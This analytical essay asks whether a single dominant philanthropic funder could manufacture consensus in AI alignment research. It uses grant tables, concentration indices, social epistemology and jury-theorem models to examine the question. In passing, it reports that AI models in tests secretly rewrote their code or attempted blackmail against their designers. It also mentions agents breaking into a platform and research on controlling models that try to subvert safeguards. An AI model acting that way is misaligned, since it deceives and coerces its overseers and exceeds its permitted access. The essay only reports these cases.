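# Single-funder dominance and the risk of manufactured consensus in alignment research

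## What the worry is, and what a manufactured consensus would be

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field whose boundaries are unsettled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the simplest definition of AI safety, which covers every project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, fits poorly with how many people in the field talk about their work.

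Many alignment researchers work at AI companies, and others work in universities, government institutes and small nonprofits. The nonprofits and some of the academics usually rely on philanthropic grants, each of which funds a stated purpose for a limited term, after which the group has to apply again. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that philanthropy should fund this work because frontier companies collect the rewards of more capable AI immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people.

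Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership, begun in 2011, between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership later took the name Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, saying that the change reflected its work advising many donors instead of mainly one (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures is still by far the largest of those donors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. The two big pooled funds it had launched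 by then were for lead poisoning and economic growth, so the new name alone doesn't show that AI safety funding has become less concentrated.

### The charge

Much of the criticism comes from inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good, and in which both the funder and many of its grantees have roots. The critics seldom allege a plot, and everyone in the process they describe may be acting honestly. Grantmakers back the proposals that look promising to them, and that judgment depends on how they picture the danger. Researchers who share their picture get money, hire staff and train students, while those who don't find other work or learn to describe their projects in the funder's terms. After some years, newcomers see a field in broad agreement and take that agreement as a reason to share its beliefs. So do the grantmakers, who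 consult the field's experts when they judge the next round of proposals.

In some kinds of charity, results can show a funder that it is wrong. A foundation that buys malaria nets on a mistaken theory can find out by counting deaths. The catastrophes that AI safety grants aim to prevent have not happened, so funders cannot check those grants in the same way. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that philanthropy has poor feedback loops, and says that when the goal is to reduce the chance of global catastrophe, its staff rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison than on formal cost-effectiveness analysis. AI safety funding therefore depends more on expert opinion than public health funding does, and it matters more whether the experts reached their opinions independently.

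The prospect of another large fortune gave the argument a new form in 2026. All seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation at the time. It described a public share sale as likely within the coming year, which would free more of that wealth for giving. Critics expect donors from the company to favour groups whose work suits it, such as evaluators and alignment researchers, over groups that want AI development stopped. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of withholding money from her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal doesn't show whether that was the motive, since a funder that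 simply thought the campaign a poor use of money would also have refused. Others reply that Anthropic employs thousands of people with differing views, and that governments and older foundations have begun to pay for safety work.

The worry in Transformer extends beyond one company's interests. Many of the nonprofits that monitor Anthropic employ people who share its staff's worldview, so the new money would reinforce an outlook that already prevails. More donors would help only if they made their own decisions, and they may well defer to Coefficient Giving. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Its criticism is therefore slight evidence against the idea that grantees dare not speak, though the criticism was gentle and came with praise for the funder's openness.

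On 2 October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, in which it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, Open Philanthropy had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI was raising the returns to technical safety research, and it was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been making grants there. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. The essay is an appeal to donors, so the funder had reason to stress gaps that new money could fill. It conceded concentration and errors of judgement, but not the critics' further claim that grantees agree with one another because of who pays them. The degree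 of concentration also depends on whether government money is counted, since according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* it overtook philanthropy in the field around 2023.

### Agreement on what?

Convergence means that research groups come to share views, topics or methods, whatever the cause. It is a manufactured consensus if the agreement came from selection, steering or social pressure rather than evidence, even if nobody intended it. Homogenization means that questions, methods or assumptions become less varied, which can happen while people in the field still disagree about the answers.

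Two groups may agree on a conclusion, for instance that present training methods will produce systems that deceive their makers. They may agree on a topic, such as how to keep control of a model that is working against its users. They may agree on method, for instance by preferring experiments on existing models to mathematical theory. Or they may share an unstated background assumption, such as that the chief danger is humans losing control of AI rather than a few humans using AI to seize power.

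Money doesn't influence topics, conclusions and background assumptions equally. A funder can openly draw researchers to a topic by publishing a request for proposals, a public call that lists the research it wants to pay for. An outsider who counts forty groups working on that topic has learned what a funder paid for, not that forty groups independently judged the topic important. Conclusions are harder to influence because results can contradict what the funder hoped for, and rivals can check them. Background assumptions are the awkward case because a grantmaker can select for them without noticing, and few experiments test them.

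Research topics do not always follow grants either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, receives about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. AI companies do a good deal of this research in-house, and grant records would not show that spending, so the gap may reflect company funding more than independence from funding.

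### When agreement is a reason to believe

The philosopher Boaz Miller asked in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) when someone who cannot check a claim may believe it because the experts agree. He answered that agreement supports a claim when the experts' shared knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement.

Other explanations for the experts' agreement have to be ruled out first. They may be right by luck, like a person who reads the correct time off a broken watch. They may suffer from what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, in which misleading evidence or a shared bias keeps them wrong and they have almost no chance of noticing. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. Miller takes an example from John Beatty's work on a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. The leading geneticists who drafted it hid major disagreements about safe levels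 of atomic radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. A manufactured consensus in alignment research could be a case of epistemic misfortune, if the funder had picked people with the same bias, or a false show of agreement like the geneticists', if grantees kept their doubts to themselves.

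Miller sets out three conditions that together make knowledge the likely explanation:

- Social calibration: the experts share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: varied lines of evidence all seem to support the view, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, in sector and in financial ties.

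All of them are matters of degree, and none requires unanimity. There is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists deny it. Calibration already looks weak in a field that has not settled what "AI safety" covers.

The diversity condition is the one that bears on funding, and Miller defends it with a thought experiment. In it, epidemiological studies and chemical studies of how smoke changes in open air support a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. We then learn that tobacco companies supported every study, directly or indirectly. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement, even though the studies themselves have not changed. The parallel with alignment research is imperfect, since a tobacco company needs a particular answer to protect its sales and a foundation has no product to sell. But Miller also wants diversity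 to guard against influences nobody has thought of, much as a randomised trial controls for unknown confounders. On that ground, a common funder weakens a consensus even if the funder wants only the truth.

Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* sets out Jacob Stegenga's objection to the diversity condition. Stegenga holds that good procedure is enough, meaning one that takes in all the available evidence, weighs it on several criteria, and limits how freely people can interpret it. He thinks diversity tends to go with the first two but is not necessary, and that too much of it can get in the way of the third. The dispute is over whether method alone can limit interpretation. Evidence about AI systems that nobody has built yet leaves a lot of room for interpretation, so Miller's side of the argument seems stronger there.

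According to Miller, when a consensus fails the test, the number of experts who hold the view no longer gives outsiders a reason for extra credence in it. The view may still be true, and the people who hold it may have excellent reasons.

A bad consensus can also have more than one cause. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, when the actual cause was a bacterium. Miller attributes the consensus to several independent factors: an influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist, a theory that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies' interest in selling antacids for life instead of one course of antibiotics. So anyone who finds a funder's influence in alignment research will still have to ask how much of the agreement it explains.

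### How money could produce agreement

Selection is the simplest route to a manufactured consensus. Suppose a hundred researchers hold varied views and a funder supports the thirty whose views resemble its own. Nobody changes their mind, yet a survey of working researchers five years later finds that they agree.

Steering happens when a funder suggests a project, attaches conditions or announces what it will pay for next, and grantees and applicants adjust their plans. In his letter, Berger warns against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He also writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well. These are statements of intent, and applicants may still guess at what the funder wants.

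A funder can also give everyone the same information. It pays for the forecasts, retreats and shared offices through which the same reports and talk circulate. Researchers may then reason independently but from the same information, so a mistake in it turns up in everyone's conclusions.

The last route is to make dissent risky. A group with one major donor and a grant that ends next year has a reason to keep criticism to itself, whether or not the donor would mind. This changes what people say in public but may not change their private opinions.

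### Other explanations for the same agreement

Researchers may agree because they have seen the same evidence. Coefficient Giving notes that in artificial tests, AI models have secretly rewritten their code or attempted to blackmail their designers, and people can read such results regardless of who pays them. The recent growth of technical safety work seems to fit this explanation. According to Berger, better models had made safety experiments more tractable by early 2025, and the funder's technical grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Another fund had already moved into this work. In this case, the large funder seems to have responded to the evidence rather than shaped it.

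Shared training is another possible explanation for agreement among researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how ideas spread there through career advice, web forums, forecasts, papers and prize competitions. People who entered the field the same way may think alike for that reason. But this explanation is only partly separate from the funding one, because the funder also pays for some of the training. It has supported BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained over 4,500 people, and MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Open Philanthropy gave MATS's forerunner $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of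 its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

Shared AI models could also make researchers' conclusions more alike. Alignment researchers run experiments on models from a handful of companies and use the same models to write code and draft papers, so a quirk of one model can become a finding or influence thinking in many groups at once. Grantmakers use these models too, and Berger's letter mentions staff sharing Claude tools for grant write-ups. If applicants and assessors both rely on the same model, proposals could become more alike without anyone at the foundation wanting that.

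AI companies can also offer safety researchers millions of dollars a year, enough that Coefficient Giving struggles to compete for staff. Researchers who hope for such a job have reason to work on what the companies value. Some groups avoid financial ties to the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But the companies' influence is not fully separate from the funder's. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei.

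### What would tell them apart

Each explanation leads one to expect something that the others do not, or not to the same degree.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Selection | Grantees already held the shared view when they applied, and applicants whom the funder turned down held other views |
| Steering | The same people change topic or method soon after a grant or a new call for proposals, and colleagues with other money do not |
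| Same information | Agreement follows who attended which meetings and read which reports, even among people who never took a grant, and they make the same mistakes |
| Costly dissent | Researchers disagree more in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and speak up once they have other income |
| Shared evidence | Views shift after a published result, and shift as much among people with no tie to the funder |
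| Shared training | Views go with the course or the mentor, including on courses the funder did not pay for |
| Same AI models | Groups that use different models reach different results, whoever pays them |
| Pull of the companies | Views go with a person's employer, job prospects or shares, and company staff who never had a grant hold them too |

Selection and shared training are hard to separate in practice, because in both cases researchers hold the view before their first grant. Separating them requires comparing grantees with rejected applicants who took the same courses, so studying grantees alone is not enough. The funder's selection explains the grantees' agreement if the rejected applicants hold different views, but not if they hold the same one.

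## Grant records: how concentrated the money is

The fullest recent count of AI safety philanthropy is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public. Manifund revises the bulletin as funders release new figures. The 1 November 2026 edition counts $409 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, across 232 published grants, and forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which came second in 2025, directed about $60 million.

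| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 ($M) | 2026, expected ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
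| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Pool of several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helps to fund | 0 | 11 |
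| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Open platform for donors | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Some of these figures come from grant records, some from job advertisements, and some are guesses. The forecasts have changed considerably. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled Longview's six-month growth to get a full-year estimate of roughly $350 million. Manifund has since cut that estimate to $200 million. Over the same months, the forecast for SFF rose from $20–40 million to $64 million.

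In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that all donors together gave about $9 million to the field in 2017.

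### From shares to an index

Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total is 409 / 566, or 72%. Its expected share for 2026 is 1,000 / 1,852, or 54%.

A single share ignores how the rest of the money is divided, and it matters whether a dominant funder faces one sizeable rival or fifty tiny ones. The Herfindahl index takes account of this by squaring every funder's share and adding the squares. For 2025 the sum runs as follows:

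- Coefficient Giving: 0.722² = 0.522
- Longview: 0.106² = 0.011
- the six other funders with a figure above zero, together: 0.008
- total: 0.54

For 2026, Coefficient Giving contributes 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the other ten funders 0.008, which makes 0.33.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index value. That number is just under two for 2025 and three for 2026, although the table has thirteen rows. Simply counting funders would be even more misleading, since Manifund's grant database, Trace, lists over 800.

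American competition authorities use the same index to judge mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800 out of 10,000, or 0.18 on the scale used here. Five equal firms would exceed that threshold, at 0.20, and six would fall below it, at 0.167. AI safety philanthropy scored three times the threshold in 2025 and will score nearly twice the threshold in 2026 if the forecasts hold. The index cannot drop below 0.18 unless Coefficient Giving's share falls below about 42%, however the other money is divided. But the threshold comes from experience with firms that compete for customers, and nobody has shown that the range of research ideas narrows at the same level of concentration.

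Funding is less concentrated by number of grants than by dollars. Five of the funders active in 2025 published how many grants they made. Coefficient Giving made 45% of those 511 grants, Manifund 28%, and SFF 17%. Staff and the 2026 money are similarly concentrated. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving employs 75 of the roughly 140 people who work on AI safety grants at the funders in the table.

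### What the count leaves out

The $409 million combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Its AI fund gave $324 million. The second fund gave $85 million and covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of its money may have gone to risks other than AI. Excluding the second fund lowers the 2025 share to 67%.

However, the public record understates Coefficient Giving's dominance for the current year because some grants are unpublished. Manifund points out that Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant to the research group Resolution, a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The database's total for 2026 was about $287 million in the bulletin's November edition, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone.

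Gaps elsewhere in the table matter less. Astralis has no entry for 2025, though it gave more than $30 million in its first eighteen months. If it had given all of that in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share for that year would be 69%. Some money also appears twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. AISTOF gives partly through Manifund, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Removing all of BlueDot's grants and the other two overlaps raises Coefficient Giving's 2026 share by only half a percentage point.

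Government money could matter much more, depending on what one counts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding at £27 million. Adding the full amount to the 2026 table would lower Coefficient Giving's share by about one percentage point, to 53%. Part of the £27 million isn't government money. The programme's backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Microsoft, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for it.

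*A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that governments have overtaken philanthropy in funding, which implies far more government money than the Alignment Project's. If governments had only matched the philanthropic total in 2025, Coefficient Giving would have supplied 36% of the combined money.

The AI companies' own safety teams are the largest unknown, because their budgets don't appear in grant records. Bringing Coefficient Giving's 2026 share down to 30% would take nearly $1.5 billion of additional spending. A thousand company researchers, each costing $1.5 million a year in pay and computing, would be enough. That staffing figure is only an illustration, but it isn't absurd given the salaries that companies offer.

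Whether company and government spending belongs in the total depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that independent research groups agree because they share a funder, company payrolls are irrelevant, since nonprofits can't draw on them, and the figures of 54% to 72% are roughly right. If the claim is about agreement across all of alignment research, company and government researchers are part of that agreement. Their budgets then belong in the total, and Coefficient Giving may pay for well under half of the work.

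### How much a group depends on its funder

A funder's share of the field's total funding doesn't show how much any particular group depends on that funder. A dominant funder could in principle provide less than half of the income of every group it supports, and a tiny funder could be some group's only source of income. A better test of dependence is whether anyone else could become the group's majority funder if the current one left.

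At least $252 million of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants must have gone to groups that received more from it than from all the other funders in the table combined. Those other funders gave $157 million in total, so groups that got half or less of their grant income from Coefficient Giving could have received at most $157 million from it. On the 2026 forecasts, the minimum falls to $148 million. The true amounts are probably higher, because much of the other funders' money goes to groups that Coefficient Giving doesn't support. However, some groups have income from outside the table, and a grant that covers several years can make a group look dependent in the year it is recorded.

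Many leading grantees want to avoid this position, and their caution can cost them money. Coefficient Giving says that a cap on its share of a group's funding can work like a matching scheme, in which a dollar from another donor unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures. A group that can't raise the other donor's dollar therefore gets neither. Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that groups he and his colleagues at Coefficient Giving rate highly can be short of funds partly because they are trying to diversify and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

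Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a group doing theoretical and experimental alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution openly accepts that Coefficient Giving will be its sole funder at first, and hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has results. The grant is slightly larger than the 2025 total from all the other funders in the table, although it may be spent over several years. Only Longview and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give more than $160 million to the entire field in 2026, so few funders could replace Coefficient Giving.

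Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI models under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards, would be nearly as hard to rescue. In early September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving later wrote that its staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. That is about $35 million a year, as much as SFF gave all its grantees in 2025. A third large grant, $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI, is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in the previous four years.

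An organization that lists several funders can still depend mostly on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's principal supporters for 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), a copy of one of Coefficient Giving's grant records, shows $28.7 million going to FAR.AI in September 2025. If the total was close to $30 million, Coefficient Giving supplied about 95% of it.

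Small funders can still decide which groups get started. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people with grant budgets to spend at their own discretion gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group, in August 2023. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution. Its first backers chose it without Coefficient Giving, but its researchers now rely on Coefficient Giving's money.

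### Whether the other funders are separate

The index assumes that each row of the table is a separate decision-maker. If two funders with shares *a* and *b* act as one, the index rises by 2*ab*, the formula the Department of Justice applies to mergers. If Longview had copied Coefficient Giving in 2025, the index would have risen by 2 × 0.722 × 0.106, or 0.15, to 0.69. There is no sign that Longview did so, and Coefficient Giving describes both Longview and AISTOF as independent.

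Coefficient Giving also influences money it doesn't hold. In October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant sums to AI safety. By the spring of 2026 Muehlhauser was writing of dozens of such funders, some with billions to give. Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving is based on its published grants, so it probably misses much of what these donors give on its advice. Part of the purpose of this advice is to find donors for projects that Good Ventures won't support, such as some conservative policy groups, but the same staff still judge which of those projects are good.

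Some of the funds also share donors. In SFF's main round of 2026, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million the fund recommended and Tallinn supplied the rest. Both are also backing the first round of Lightcone Commons, with about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn according to the launch plans. Counting Moskovitz's contributions as Coefficient Giving's raises its 2026 share from 54% to 56% and the index from 0.33 to 0.35.

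That adjustment makes sense for someone who worries that Moskovitz could lose his fortune or his interest. For questions about manufactured consensus, though, who chooses the projects usually matters more than whose money it is. The adjustment makes less sense for someone worried about uniform judgement, because twelve part-time recommenders, not Coefficient Giving's staff, assessed SFF's applications.

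People move between the funders too. Julian Hazell, who heads AI strategy at Astralis, used to make grants at Coefficient Giving. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, and Ajeya Cotra, who left Coefficient Giving in 2025, both advise Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Michael Belinsky led that programme until July 2026, when he moved to the OpenAI Foundation. The US National Science Foundation ran a joint grant programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy, so government money has not been wholly separate either. None of this proves that the funders think alike. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and people in any small profession often move between employers.

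There is some direct evidence that SFF's choices only partly overlap with Coefficient Giving's. When a commenter asked Muehlhauser about SFF's latest grants, he replied that many had gone to groups that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund generously. But he didn't know many of the others, and he had specific information that made him doubtful about some. Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. But SFF provides only 3% to 6% of the money, so it can't do much to offset the larger funder's choices.

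### New money from AI companies

The July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rise to prominence had not yet brought in many new donors. Anthropic's stock market listing may change that. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation that KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put at $1.5 trillion. The March figure of $37.8 billion for the co-founders' pledges was based on a much lower valuation, but the pledges are not legally binding.

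Anthropic has separately pledged 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Little of this money may go to safety researchers outside the company. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will wholly own the fund, which will be a company, that Anthropic's safety research will continue in-house, and that Anthropic named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the money. Anthropic's co-founders and staff are more likely sources of AI safety grants. About half of its employees take part in its donation-matching schemes, an early version of which added three dollars for every dollar donated.

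The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson values at about $130 billion, and it appoints the company's board. Another OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, leads the foundation's work on AI risks. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for that work, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them or offered a way to apply. The $250 million in the table is Manifund's estimate. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 62%.

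Forecasts of the total are very large but imprecise. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list their shares. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of $37–100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation. Both figures cover giving to all causes.

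Suppose AI safety received another $1 billion a year, one-fortieth of Berger's figure, on top of the funding in the 2026 table. If ten new donors each gave $100 million and made their own decisions, the index would fall to 0.15, below the merger threshold. If a single new foundation gave the whole billion, the index would be 0.26. But if the new donors all followed Coefficient Giving's recommendations, it would effectively direct $2 billion of the $2.85 billion total, and the index would rise to 0.51, close to its 2025 level.

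The index also misses the possibility that ten independent-minded donors could all hold stock in the same few companies. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If the shares fell sharply, the donors would probably cut back together, and grantees who had spread their income over several of them would lose it all at once. Something similar happened to the field on a smaller scale in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its foundation's grants ended.

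Critics expect Anthropic's donors to favour work that suits the company, and donors could do so without bad faith. A co-founder who has pledged most of a fortune still wants it to be large when they give it away, and may sincerely find proposals that threaten the company's value less convincing. Many of the new donors would share that bias, so having more donors would do little to protect against it.

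Some groups could not use the new money even if the donors were fair. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the OpenAI Foundation could afford to replace it, but outsiders would have reason to doubt Redwood's next report on OpenAI. METR could not use the money either, because it has a rule against industry funding. New AI wealth may therefore not reduce such groups' dependence on Coefficient Giving. A training programme or a group of alignment theorists could accept the money more easily.

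The older fortunes also have some ties to the AI industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and the company's announcement also named Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic as investors. They may since have sold or given away those shares. Some funders have set rules to limit such ties. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now donate their shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial stake in companies that their policy grants could affect.

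## Formal models: what agreement among groups with one funder is worth

Grant records show that many alignment groups share a funder, but not how much this weakens their agreement as evidence. Formal models can quantify the effect once someone specifies how the shared funding influences the groups' conclusions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. He considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is right. Every voter picks the right one with the same probability, *p*, and no voter's choice depends on anyone else's. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right. With *p* = 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, while the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 83% in a group of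 21 and 98% in a group of 101. Condorcet used the result to argue for letting more people take part in decisions, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020).

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: voters are equally competent, do better than chance, act independently, and each choose exactly one of two options. Research groups break several of these, since they differ in skill and have more than two agendas to choose from. Shared funding mainly threatens independence, but it could also undermine the assumption that each voter does better than chance. If a bias common to all the groups lowered *p*, each group's chance of being right, to 0.4, a majority of 101 groups would be right only 2% of the time, and adding more groups would lower that further.

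Votes can depend on one another because people deliberate, draw on the same information or vote strategically, according to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021). Researchers with a common funder may do all three. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example of how much dependence can weaken a majority vote. A number *t* is drawn at random between a small minimum and 1, and each voter then picks the better candidate with probability *t*. If the minimum is 0.1, the average voter is right 55% of the time. But all voters share the same *t*, so whenever it falls below one half, most of a large electorate is likely to be wrong. A majority of a million such voters is right less than 56% of the time, hardly better than one voter alone.

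### The effective number of opinions

Statisticians summarise this kind of dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the groups' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors. Suppose *n* groups each estimate something, and each estimate has variance σ², a measure of how far it tends to stray from the truth. The average of the *n* estimates has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

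*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of opinions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how much a team of AI models gains from voting. For 20 groups with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 / 6.7, or about 3. A hundred groups would count as 3.3, and the limit for any number of groups is 1/ρ, which also rounds to 3.3. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding groups. At ρ = 0.1, the original 20 groups would count as 6.9.

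Correlation makes a majority vote much less accurate when each group is only slightly better than chance. If each group is right with probability *p* = 0.6, a majority of 20 independent groups is right about 81% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to about 64%. The loss is smaller on questions that a single group can answer reliably, such as whether a published experiment replicates.

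The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much extra funders would help. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between groups with the same funder and 0.1 between groups with different funders, who still read the same papers and trained in the same places. Twenty groups under one funder are then worth 3.0 independent opinions. They are worth 4.3 if split evenly between two funders, 5.4 if split between four, and 6.9 if each group has its own funder. Most of the gain comes from the first few funders. In 2025, AI safety philanthropy was about as concentrated as it would be with just under two equal funders, so on these assumptions a few more independent funders would help noticeably.

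Survey agreement alone can't be used to estimate ρ, because ρ is the correlation between groups' errors, and groups can agree closely without sharing any errors, as chemists do about the boiling point of water. Estimating ρ requires questions whose answers later become known, so that one can check whether the groups erred in the same direction. Some questions about what the next generation of AI models will do could be used for this, but the questions about future catastrophe that divide people most can't.

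### When the funder picks groups for their views

In the correlation formula, shared funding affects each group's judgement. Selection by the funder can make agreement uninformative even if every group judges carefully and independently, because outsiders hear only from the groups the funder kept funding.

In a hypothetical case, five groups all endorse a research agenda. Each would endorse it with probability 0.7 if the agenda is promising and 0.4 if it is not, so a single endorsement is weak evidence. An outsider starts with even odds that the agenda is promising.

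- If the agenda is promising, five independent groups all endorse it with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168.
- If it is not, they all endorse it with probability 0.4⁵ = 0.010.
- The first number is 16.4 times the second, so the odds move from 1 to 1 to 16.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the funder chose these groups because they endorse the agenda. If it did, the outsider would see five endorsements whether or not the agenda was promising. The probability of five endorsements becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.168 = 0.251 if the agenda is promising and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.109 if it isn't. The ratio drops from 16.4 to 2.3, and the outsider should be only about 70% confident. At a 50% chance of selection, the ratio is 1.16 and the outsider should be about 54% confident, so the five endorsements should barely change the outsider's view.

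Adding more groups can make matters worse:

| Groups, all endorsing | No selection | 10% chance of selection | 50% chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 61% | 55% |
| 3 | 84% | 72% | 56% |
| 5 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 56% | 51% |

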